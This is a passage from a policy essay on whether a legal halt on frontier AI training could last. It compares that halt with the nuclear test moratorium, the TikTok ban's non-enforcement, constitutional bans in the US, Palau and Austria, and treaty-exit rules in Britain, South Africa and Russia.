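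The programme also gave the weapons laboratories work, money and a formal role in assessing the stockpile. Congress requires the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command to assess it every year and report to the president and Congress. In August 2024 the agency's administrator said there were "no technical reasons" to test. A president who wanted a test to check reliability would have to overrule the people who know most about the weapons, and those same people would have to carry out the test. But the annual assessment could also work against the moratorium if a director reported a fault that only a nuclear explosion could resolve.

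Reciprocity also mattered. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind if others tested. The United States has carried out many more tests than Russia or China and has better computers to use the data. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that November that new American tests would let both rivals resume testing and catch up. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports that specialists agree on this point. Some former Trump officials disagree, and one argued in 2024 that the country needs to test new weapons to stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles.

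Nuclear testing is also slow to restart. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences attributed the wait more to environmental, health and safety rules than to engineering. The president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so a determined president could probably shorten the wait.

Under a halt on frontier AI, Congress could similarly pay laboratories to secure and study the models they already have, and ask their directors for an annual assessment. But stewardship worked because weapon designers mainly needed the old weapons to keep working, whereas AI companies want new capabilities, which a halt would forbid. The argument from reciprocity is also less persuasive for AI, because a nuclear power that has run a thousand tests gains little from another, while a leading AI company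 may expect each new training run to extend its lead.

### Trump's order to resume testing

In October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests American warheads, and does so constantly without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements from his vice president and defence secretary did not settle which.

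His officials kept open the option of nuclear testing in 2026. In February, days after the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired, they said they were considering tests, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), which relayed New York Times reporting. In March a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the administration had made "no decision specifically on how or what any testing program would look like". Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported that he did not rule out underground explosions. He also repeated the American charge, denied by both countries, that Russia and China have secretly conducted such tests, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

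By autumn the administration was trying to check on China. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help the United States detect a kind of test that China is alleged to conduct in secret. A few days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

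The United States does not appear to have conducted a nuclear explosion after Trump's order. This is limited evidence of the moratorium's strength, because preparing a test would normally take at least two years and barely a year had passed.

### The law against TikTok

TikTok has more than 170 million American users and a Chinese parent company, ByteDance. US officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain those users' data. In 2020 Trump tried to ban the app by executive order, but federal courts found that he had exceeded his emergency powers. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating safeguards with ByteDance without reaching a deal.

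In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to give up control of TikTok's American business. After that date, any company that distributed, maintained or updated the app in the United States risked civil penalties of up to $5,000 per user. For an app store serving all of TikTok's American users, the maximum penalty would be $850 billion.

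The Act gave the president two powers, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was progressing. He would also decide whether a sale was a "qualified divestiture", meaning that it ended Chinese control and left no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm.

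TikTok and some of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously ruled against them a week later, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the Act burdened speech, but reasoned that the government was trying to protect data and did not object to anything people said on the app. A law with such a purpose has to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, which is a fairly lenient test.

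The government could make a similar defence of a halt statute that capped training compute, because the cap would apply whatever content a model was meant to produce. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they relied partly on a foreign adversary's ability to control TikTok. An American AI company could argue that the ruling didn't extend to it because no foreign adversary could control it.

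### Five orders not to enforce

Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, returned to office the day after the ban took effect. Instead of using the 90-day extension, he ordered the Justice Department to "take no action to enforce" the Act, in the words of the White House's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025). AEI's *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban* had predicted before the deadline that he could delay enforcement this way. The first four dates below come from the fifth order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* gives the fifth delay as 120 days.

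| Trump signed the order on | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

An order like this does not fully protect a company, because a later president could still sue it. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore wrote to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other firms on 5 April 2025. In the letters, collected in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told each company that it had not violated the Act and would incur no liability for serving TikTok up to 19 June. She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them.

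Bondi argued that the Act, "properly read," does not infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that Trump had found a sudden shutdown would interfere with those powers. She noted that only the attorney general may enforce the Act, and promised to intervene in lawsuits to protect that authority.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replies that the Act is too clear for this reading, because Congress spelled out the one delay it would accept. He describes the department's approach to the law as "vetoing it after the fact" rather than interpreting it. He relies on Congress's power over foreign commerce and on the narrowness of the 2015 passport ruling. He also thinks the waivers would probably not bind a later administration. The government generally has five years to seek federal civil penalties, so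 an attorney general who took office in January 2029 could in theory still sue over everything the companies did, though the companies evidently thought that unlikely.

Prosecutors cannot pursue every violation, and American judges rarely second-guess which cases they choose. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. In 2023 it held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. Trump's orders went well beyond choosing cases, since he suspended a whole statute for named companies before they had acted. But a court can consider that difference only if someone has standing to sue.

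### The sale and the lawsuit

On 22 January 2026, a day before the fifth order ran out, TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its American business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX own 45 per cent between them, and eight other investors own 35 per cent, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the Act's 20 per cent limit.

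Trump had already found that the plan was a qualified divestiture, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced in September. It is doubtful that the plan met the Act's terms. The venture said it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American data, but critics say ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Such a license looks a lot like the cooperation the Act prohibits. The Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party promised a hearing on the issue.

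In March 2026 two software engineers, Zhaocheng Tan and Garrett Reid, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the delays and the deal unlawful. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and say the deal cost them money (CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). A former ByteDance employee joined them in April, claiming that the deal had reduced the value of his stock and caused him to lose his job.

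The government's defence shows how hard such a case is to bring. It argued that shareholders cannot sue over an injury to their company, that the losses were speculative, and that ByteDance, not the government, had dismissed the employee. It also argued that the plaintiffs had missed a 90-day deadline, which it counted from Trump's finding in September 2025. The plaintiffs count from his approval of the final deal in January. In July the court left these objections to the judges who will hear the whole case, and by mid-November it had not ruled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. Alphabet and Meta could have shown a more direct injury, but neither joined the suit, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google had received one of Bondi's waivers.

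The Act had some effect, since ByteDance would hardly have given up four fifths of the American business without the threat of a ban. But the app stayed available for a year after the Act's deadline. A defender of Trump could say that he used the time to get a better result than a shutdown, but Congress had already decided how much time to allow.

A president needs more help from others to break the nuclear testing ban than the TikTok ban, and that difference is important for a halt. Resuming tests would take money from Congress, cooperation from the weapons laboratories and probably two years, while he only had to tell prosecutors not to enforce the TikTok ban. Frontier training is closer to the TikTok case, because private companies do it and already have the equipment. If only the attorney general could enforce a halt statute, a letter like Bondi's could assure a company that a training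 run it had not yet started was lawful.

### A ban that Congress renews every year

Congress can sometimes write a ban so that official inaction keeps it in place. It has done this for heritable embryo editing, in which an embryo's genes are changed in a way that its descendants would inherit. American researchers must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before testing such a treatment on people, and a trial can normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. In December 2015 Congress attached a rider, or condition, to a spending act. The rider bars the agency from using its money even to acknowledge an application for heritable editing and treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

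The rider expires with each year's spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it. Opponents have to remove it from a large bill that both parties need to pass, and when Congress extends the previous year's funding instead, the old conditions normally carry over. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, but the full committee put it back. Few companies have wanted to edit embryos, and scientists worldwide condemned the Chinese researcher who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A lapse would do limited damage, because the agency could still refuse each application on its merits.

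A similar rider could forbid an agency to license training runs above a halt's ceiling, provided a permanent statute already made unlicensed runs illegal. But AI companies would have far more money at stake than fertility clinics do, and they could lobby against the rider every year. The rider also wouldn't stop a company from training without a licence if the Justice Department chose not to enforce the statute.

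## Bans written into constitutions in the United States, Palau and Austria

Removing a ban from a constitution normally takes a much larger majority than repealing an ordinary law, whereas a spending rider can lapse in any year. The United States, Palau and Austria have each written a ban into their constitutions. Americans repealed theirs in less than fifteen years, and Palauans lifted theirs for the one agreement it had been blocking. Austria's has lasted, but so has a similar ban in New Zealand that Parliament could repeal by a simple majority.

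### Prohibition

The temperance movement had campaigned against alcohol for decades before Congress took up a constitutional ban. The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 65 to 20 in August 1917, the House approved it by 282 to 128 in December, and Congress sent it to the states on 18 December. Three quarters of the 48 states had ratified it by 16 January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It prohibited making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors", but not drinking or owning them.

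The amendment neither set penalties nor defined "intoxicating liquors". Congress did both in the Volstead Act, which it passed over President Woodrow Wilson's veto in October 1919. The act covered any drink with more than 0.5 per cent alcohol, including beer and wine, although some members of Congress had assumed the amendment meant only spirits.

Because the definition was in a statute, Congress could loosen the ban without amending the Constitution. The Moderation League of New York, founded in 1923 by a few wealthy opponents of Prohibition, campaigned for a looser definition because repealing the amendment seemed impossible. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt signed an act that legalised beer of up to 3.2 per cent alcohol. Americans could buy it from 7 April, while the Eighteenth Amendment was still in force.

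Enforcement also depended on ordinary politics. Congress had to fund federal agents every year and never paid for enough of them to police the whole country. The amendment let the states enforce the ban too but did not require them to, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. In 1926 the Moderation League surveyed 602 police departments and found that violations had risen sharply, though the League had an obvious interest in that result.

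By 1932 the Depression had made the lost liquor taxes and jobs matter much more, and the Democrats won that year's elections on a platform that included repeal. In February 1933 the Senate voted for the Twenty-first Amendment by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121, almost the same margin by which it had proposed the ban. Congress sent the amendment to specially elected state conventions because the temperance lobby was strong in the state legislatures. Most candidates for the conventions declared in advance how they would vote, so the elections worked much like referendums. The thirty-sixth state ratified on 5 December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed repeal.

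Thirteen states could block the repeal of Prohibition, so repeal looked hopeless for most of the time the ban was in force. A threshold like this protects a ban only while opponents of repeal are spread across enough states, and by 1933 they no longer were.

An amendment on AI could have the same gap between the constitutional ban and the statute that implements it. If the amendment banned "frontier" training but left Congress to set the compute limit, a later Congress could raise the limit by an ordinary vote. If the amendment itself set the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP, Congress could not raise it. Congress could still pass a lower limit as algorithms improved, but a later Congress could repeal that lower limit by an ordinary vote.

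### Palau's three-quarters rule

Palau, a Pacific archipelago, was a United Nations trust territory under American administration when it wrote its constitution in 1979. The Palau Constitutional Convention's *Constitution of the Republic of Palau* (1979) restricts nuclear weapons in two clauses. One bans the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants and their waste in Palau, unless three quarters of the votes in a referendum on that specific question approve. The other requires the same majority for any international agreement that authorises nuclear weapons.

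The United States objected before the convention had finished. *The Last Trusteeship*, a law journal study (Slocum 1990), quotes a cable in which the American ambassador warned that the proposed ban could stop American warships from passing through Palau and would create "problems of the utmost gravity". The delegates kept the ban, and 92 per cent of voters approved the draft in July 1979. Palau's legislature then annulled that result for fear of losing a deal with Washington, and a commission rewrote the clauses to suit the Americans. Only 31 per cent voted for the rewritten version. In July 1980 the original text went back to voters, and 78 per cent approved it.

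The deal was the Compact of Free Association, which Palauans voted on eight times. It offered Palau self-government and about $460 million over fifteen years in return for American control of its defence. It also let the United States operate nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable ships there without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons.

| Vote on the Compact | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
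| 10 February 1983 | 4,452 | 2,715 | 62.1% |
| 4 September 1984 | 4,290 | 2,103 | 67.1% |
| 21 February 1986 | 5,079 | 1,957 | 72.2% |
| 2 December 1986 | 5,789 | 2,986 | 66.0% |
| 30 June 1987 | 5,574 | 2,673 | 67.6% |
| 21 August 1987 | 5,964 | 2,201 | 73.0% |
| 6 February 1990 | 4,633 | 2,988 | 60.8% |
| 9 November 1993 | 5,081 | 2,347 | 68.4% |

Politicians twice tried to treat a majority as enough to approve the Compact. Both governments declared it approved after the 1983 vote, but a Palauan court held that it was not, because only 53 per cent had voted yes on a separate question about nuclear substances. Negotiators then changed the Compact to follow the constitution's wording, and Palau's president declared it approved after the vote of February 1986. Ibedul Yutaka Gibbons, a traditional leader, and other islanders sued. The appeal judges concluded from the record of the 1979 convention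 that the ban on "use" and storage covered ships in transit. According to a letter from the plaintiffs' lawyer, printed in the United Nations' *Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1986), the court found that three sections of the Compact breached the nuclear clauses.

Supporters of the Compact next tried to change the constitution. On 4 August 1987, 73 per cent of voters approved an amendment to lower the threshold, and the Los Angeles Times' *Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (1987) reported that they had "decisively scrapped their anti-nuclear status". Seventeen days later, 73 per cent also approved the Compact, more than enough under the new rule. But Palau's congress may propose an amendment only if three quarters of each house agree, and the law proposing this one had not received enough votes. The Supreme Court of Palau therefore declared the amendment void. Under the old threshold,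 the Compact would have passed if 160 of the people who voted no had voted yes.

A petition signed by a quarter of registered voters can also put an amendment on the ballot, without a vote in congress. About 3,300 people signed one, and on 4 November 1992 the amendment passed with 62.4 per cent. It exempted the Compact from the nuclear clauses for as long as the Compact lasts, but left them in force for everything else. A year later the Compact passed with 68.4 per cent, a smaller share than it had received in two of the earlier votes it lost.

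The rule's flaw is in the amending clause. Approving nuclear weapons took three quarters of the votes, but changing that requirement took only a simple majority nationally, plus approval in three quarters of Palau's 16 states. The majority in favour of the Compact was too small to approve it under the nuclear clause but large enough to change that clause. The drafters had provided for this in a section on transition, which says that an amendment to remove a conflict with the Compact needs the same simple majority. They could have ruled out amendment by simple majority by requiring three quarters of the votes for any change to the nuclear clauses, including the voting requirement itself.

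The constitution also let the government ask again as often as it liked, so supporters needed to win only once. After the last vote, opponents argued in court that repeated votes and American economic pressure amounted to coercion. The Supreme Court of Palau rejected this in *Wong v Nakamura* (1994), noting that their lawyer had conceded he could not prove it. There had been some pressure within Palau, however. Slocum describes a memorandum of November 1986 in which a minister told government employees to campaign for the Compact and said he wanted the names of any who campaigned against it, though another minister later assured them that they could vote as they wished.

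Even so, the clause kept the Compact out for more than ten years, although a majority favoured it in every vote. Public opinion cannot explain that delay, so Palau is good evidence that a constitutional threshold can keep a ban in place by itself for a while. The threshold also let a minority of little more than a quarter overrule everyone else. The Compact is still in force. Marianas Variety's *Palau Supreme Court denies request to halt US military construction in Ngaraard* reports that a Palauan court refused to stop work on an American defence site that the Compact authorises.

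### Austria's reactor and New Zealand's harbours

Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when its government asked voters whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had backed the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted no mainly to oppose him. The plant, which had cost 5.2 billion schillings (roughly €1.4 billion after inflation), never produced any power.

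In December 1978 the Austrian parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary law. Some politicians kept trying to reverse the ban until the Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended most of those efforts. Parliament voted unanimously in 1997 to keep the country's anti-nuclear policy, and in 1999 it passed a constitutional act for a nuclear-free Austria. The act forbids building fission power stations or starting up existing ones, and bans making, storing, testing or using nuclear weapons on Austrian territory. Repealing it would take two thirds of the votes in the lower house, and a third of the members of either house could also demand a referendum.

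That act is still in force, but nobody has seriously tested it. The ban had already survived determined opposition during its more than twenty years as an ordinary law, and by the time it gained constitutional rank, hardly anyone in parliament wanted to repeal it. The act might matter if Austrian opinion turned in favour of nuclear power, because a government with a narrow majority could no longer repeal the ban alone.

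New Zealand's nuclear ban has never had constitutional protection. Prime Minister David Lange's government stopped nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships from visiting in 1984, and Parliament wrote the policy into law in June 1987. The act bars nuclear-powered ships from the country's internal waters and forbids citizens and residents from making, acquiring or controlling a nuclear explosive. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber and no entrenched constitution, so a government with a majority of one could quickly repeal the act.

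The United States pressed New Zealand to change course and in 1986 suspended its promise to defend the country under their alliance. The conservative National Party opposed the act at first but accepted it by 1990, and has not repealed it despite leading the government for about half the years since. Public support for the policy was strong enough that any leader who proposed repeal would have risked losing an election.

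These two bans suggest that lasting public agreement matters more than whether a ban is in the constitution. A country can also reach such agreement after it adopts a ban. Austrians were almost evenly divided in 1978, and the Chernobyl accident later persuaded many of the doubters. Supporters of an AI halt might hope for a similar shift, but a decade without an accident could just as easily convince people that the halt was unnecessary.

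Austria and New Zealand also gave up relatively little. Austria has plentiful hydroelectric power and can import electricity from its neighbours. New Zealand had no nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered ships, and no domestic industry wanted to build them. The United States, by contrast, has the world's leading AI companies, which could spend a great deal of money on changing public opinion.

### An American amendment on AI

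Article V of the US Constitution lets Congress propose an amendment by a vote of two thirds of each house, the same majority that overrides a veto. Two thirds of the states can instead ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, though they never have. In either case, three quarters of the states, now 38, must ratify the proposal, and Congress chooses whether they do so through their legislatures or through conventions like those of 1933. The president has no formal role in the process.

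Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment. Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, and if Congress sends the amendment to the legislatures, both chambers must approve it for the state to ratify. One opposed chamber in each of thirteen states could then defeat it. Each party has won well over thirteen states in recent presidential elections, so an AI amendment would need broad support in both parties.

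Congress can also set a deadline for ratification, and the Supreme Court upheld the seven-year limit for the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition. The states ratified it in only thirteen months. An AI amendment with similar support might be ratified as quickly, but one that took seven years could easily come after companies had trained the systems it was meant to prevent. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to cover the period before ratification.

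Unlike a treaty or a statute, the amendment would, once ratified, override any conflicting statute, even one passed later. It could also let Congress restrict the publication of dangerous AI research, which the First Amendment might otherwise prevent, although voters might reasonably fear giving the government that power. Officials would still need a statute to enforce most of the amendment, and money to pay the inspectors. If the president told prosecutors to ignore violations, as Trump did with the TikTok law, anyone who sued to compel enforcement would have the same difficulty showing standing.

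Thirteen states could also block repeal. The drafters might want a stronger safeguard, such as a clause requiring the consent of 45 states for repeal. Like Palau's threshold, this clause would do little if 38 states could first delete it by an ordinary amendment. The drafters could apply the 45-state threshold to changes to the clause itself, but *America's Amoral Constitution*, an article in the American University Law Review, argues that no rule in the US Constitution is unamendable. Whether a halt should be in the constitution at all is a separate question, because a mistaken ban would also be hard to repeal.

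### Do strict amendment rules prevent amendments?

Political scientists have had trouble confirming that constitutions change less often when they are harder to amend. The law professor Tom Ginsburg and the political scientist James Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found no significant effect from the formal rules. A country's "amendment culture", its shared attitude towards changing the constitution, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

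That measure works poorly for the United States. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, a California Law Review article, points out that the country's only previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. Measures of difficulty have problems too. An earlier study described in the same article ranked the constitutions of the United States, Germany, Japan and several other countries as tied for the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its constitution in the first 75 years.

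Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, likewise note that measures of rigidity often fail to predict how many amendments a country makes. They used data from 54 countries to look for an explanation in national culture. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, a 2023 study of the American states, found that changes in civic connectedness affected constitutional reform there.

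George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks these studies used poorly chosen variables and unsuitable statistics (*Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, 2021). He reasons that strict rules prevent amendments, while lax rules only permit them. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have low amendment rates, but countries with lax rules could have high or low ones, depending on whether their politicians want changes. An ordinary regression assumes about the same amount of scatter under strict and lax rules, so it can miss this pattern.

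He tested the idea on 103 democracies in a later book chapter, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*. His index of rigidity combines the number of bodies that must agree to an amendment with the majority each one needs. He also asked experts on each country to rate the importance of its amendments. Countries with stricter rules tended to have fewer amendments and to differ less in how many they had. By his fitted equation, a constitution with a score of 0.5 on the index would change in about 37 per cent of its democratic years, and one with a score of 1.5 in about 7 per cent.

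When Tsebelis limited the sample to the 72 most democratic countries, the result for all amendments was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, but the result for important amendments held up. Repealing a national ban on frontier AI would surely count as important. His account seems more convincing than the claim that the rules do not matter, partly because it explains why earlier studies found so little.

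But all these studies measure how often countries change their constitutions, not whether a particular ban survives. Lobbyists, voters and foreign governments press harder against some clauses than others. The United States has one of the strictest amendment rules in the world and has adopted only 27 amendments. The only one it has repealed is Prohibition, which banned a popular and profitable product.

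## Who may end a treaty in Britain, South Africa, Russia and China

An American ban, even one in the Constitution, would bind only the United States. If China could easily leave the halt and resume training, Americans would have a strong reason to repeal their own ban. The agreement would be about as durable as the weakest commitment among its major parties, so other countries' exit rules matter too.

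International law does little to enforce domestic rules on who may end a treaty. Helfer (2019) argues in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic* that a notice of withdrawal takes effect even if it violates the state's own constitution. The other parties do not have to check whether the withdrawal was constitutional, and any real constraint has to come from inside the country.

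The table gives the formal rules in four states.

| State | Who approves joining a major treaty | Who approves leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers, though the House of Commons can block ratification | Ministers, unless leaving would change domestic law |
| South Africa | Both houses of Parliament | The constitution has no rule, but a court has required Parliament's approval |
| Russia | Both houses of parliament and the president, by federal law | The same, by federal law |
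| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | The Standing Committee |

On paper, Russia and China both apply the mirror principle, which American courts have not adopted.

### Britain and the notice to leave the European Union

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and do not depend on statute. Under a convention dating from 1924, they showed treaties to Parliament before ratifying them. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 turned this practice into law. Ministers must now lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days, and can ratify it without a vote if neither house objects in that time.

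If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify after giving Parliament its reasons. If the Commons objects, the government's statement of reasons starts another 21-day period, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The Commons can object again during that period, so in theory it can block a treaty indefinitely. Ministers may skip this procedure in exceptional circumstances, which the Act does not define, but not after either house has voted against the treaty.

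Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, class Britain as a country whose legislature must approve treaties, but call it a borderline case because Parliament never has to vote in favour. An opinion article in PoliticsHome, *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls Britain an international outlier.

The 2010 Act covers only ratification, so ministers kept their older power to leave treaties. After voters chose to leave the European Union in a June 2016 referendum, Prime Minister Theresa May planned to use that power to give notice under Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty. Gina Miller, an investment manager, and other claimants argued that she needed an act of Parliament first.

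The UK Supreme Court agreed with them in January 2017, ruling by eight votes to three that only Parliament could authorise leaving the EU. The majority accepted that ministers can normally make and end treaties alone. But they can do so because a treaty does not change British law by itself, and they cannot use the prerogative to change the law. EU membership was unusual because, as Fairclough (2017) summarises the ruling in *New Judgment*, the European Communities Act 1972 had made EU law an independent source of British law that overrode even statutes. Leaving would cut off that source and take away rights that people could enforce in British courts.

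The dissenting judges thought that, in the 1972 Act, Parliament had agreed to apply EU law for as long as the treaties bound Britain, and had left ministers to decide how long that would be.

May's government introduced a very short bill two days after the judgment. The Commons passed it by 494 votes to 122 and later removed two amendments the Lords had added. May sent the notice on 29 March 2017, 64 days after the judgment. She had promised the previous October to send it by the end of March, so the case delayed her less than these dates suggest.

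The requirement did not prevent exit because an ordinary majority could satisfy it. Most members of the Commons had wanted to remain in the EU, but few were willing to defy the referendum, and the Labour opposition told its members to vote for the bill. Most of the further delay before Britain left on 31 January 2020 came from disputes in Parliament over the terms of departure. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that, until the exit took effect, Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' agreement, but no government tried to.

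The *Miller* ruling might not apply to a halt. If Parliament banned training above the ceiling in an act that defined the crime in its own text, as the American chemical weapons statute does, leaving the treaty would not change domestic law, so ministers could probably give notice of withdrawal without Parliament.

Parliament could instead use the act to require ministers to get its approval before they give notice. A later Parliament could repeal that clause by simple majority, and the government usually controls the Commons. Britain has no equivalent of the American filibuster or presidential veto. The Lords can normally delay a bill for about a year but cannot defeat it.

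### South Africa and the International Criminal Court

A South African court went further than the *Miller* judges and stopped an exit that was already under way. The dispute began in June 2015, when Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, attended a summit in Johannesburg. The International Criminal Court (ICC) wanted him for genocide, and South Africa, as a member, had a duty to arrest him. The government let him leave, and South African judges ruled that it had broken the law.

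On 19 October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The withdrawal would take effect a year later. The Democratic Alliance, the main opposition party, challenged it in court.

Section 231(2) of South Africa's constitution requires both houses of Parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country, but it does not mention leaving them. The government argued that the executive could therefore decide to leave, and that Parliament would be involved when it considered a bill to repeal the statute implementing the treaty. Three High Court judges in Pretoria rejected this argument on 22 February 2017. They reasoned that if a treaty needs Parliament's approval to bind the country, the decision to end it does too. *Dispute Resolution Alert* (2017), a note by the law firm Cliffe Dekker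 Hofmeyr, reports that the judges also found a breach of the separation of powers.

The judges also objected to the government's haste. They ordered President Jacob Zuma and two ministers to revoke the notice, according to TimesLIVE's *Court declares SA's withdrawal from International Criminal Court unconstitutional and invalid* (2017). The government did not appeal. It cancelled the withdrawal in a letter to the United Nations, registered on 7 March 2017, which cited the judgment.

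The ruling dealt with procedure and did not forbid South Africa to leave the ICC. The governing African National Congress held 249 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, so it could probably have won Parliament's approval. The government introduced a new withdrawal bill in December 2017, but Parliament never passed it. In April 2023, weeks after the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, President Cyril Ramaphosa said his party wanted to leave, but his office retracted the statement the same day.

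South Africa is therefore better evidence than Britain that domestic law can constrain the executive. The government wanted to leave and had started to withdraw, but it stopped when the court ordered it to. The order probably worked partly because the bill then had to compete with Parliament's other business, which gave the government time to lose interest.

The South African court's order also worked only because it came in time and the government obeyed it. The Rome Statute requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and almost eight months remained after the judgment. Helfer points out that if the government had defied the court, South Africa would have stopped being a member on 19 October 2017, although its domestic law implementing the Rome Statute would have stayed in force. In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice of leaving the ICC in March 2018, and opponents challenged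 him in the country's Supreme Court. The judges let the year run out without blocking the exit, and in 2021 they dismissed the case as moot.

Rules that require a legislature's approval can also weaken a treaty that a government joined without that approval. In 1997 Sri Lanka's president accepted a procedure that lets individuals complain to a UN human rights committee. Sri Lanka's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the president had no power to do so alone and that the acceptance had no legal effect in the country. Sri Lanka never formally left the procedure, but Helfer reports that it has since refused to respond to the complaints. A government that joined a halt without the approval its constitution requires would give later governments a similar excuse to ignore it.

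### Russia and the test ban treaty

Russia's constitution requires both houses of parliament to consider laws that ratify or end treaties. A 1995 statute on treaties adds that if Russia joined a treaty by federal law, it must also leave by federal law. In an emergency, the president may suspend such a treaty at once, but he must immediately inform both houses and send the lower house, the State Duma, a bill to confirm the suspension.

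Russia used the ordinary procedure in 2023 to withdraw its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it had ratified in 2000. On 5 October, Putin told a conference in Sochi that the Duma could revoke the ratification because the United States had never ratified the treaty. He added that he was not ready to say whether Russia needed to test nuclear weapons. The next day, the Duma's speaker announced that deputies would consider revoking the ratification.

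| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October | Putin suggests revoking ratification |
| 17 October | The Duma passes the bill at first reading |
| 18 October | The Duma gives final approval, 415 to 0 |
| 25 October | The Federation Council, the upper house, approves it, 156 to 0 |
| 2 November | Putin signs the law |

The process took 28 days, and nobody in either house voted against the bill. Parliament had moved even faster that February. Putin announced on the 21st that Russia would suspend New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and both houses approved the suspension the next day. The law let the president decide when Russia would resume participation.

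Speed and unanimity do not prove that a legislature cannot refuse. Many deputies may have agreed with Putin that Russia should not accept a stricter commitment than the United States had. The practical effect was also limited, because the test ban treaty had never entered into force. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

The history of START II strengthens the case that the constraint is weak. Boris Yeltsin signed the treaty, which would have cut American and Russian nuclear warheads, in January 1993. The US Senate consented in 1996, but the Duma, where the Communists and their allies opposed the treaty, repeatedly put off a vote. It approved START II only in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131, after an election had changed its membership. It also made the treaty conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. Russia declared itself free of START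 II in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

The Duma had much the same formal powers over treaties in the 1990s as in 2023, but in the 1990s its majority often opposed the president. To judge how hard it would be for Russia to leave a halt, other parties would therefore have to look at whether any Duma members were likely to oppose the president, since they could learn little from Russia's treaty law. That opposition could grow or shrink during a halt lasting thirty years.

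### China's Standing Committee and the Party

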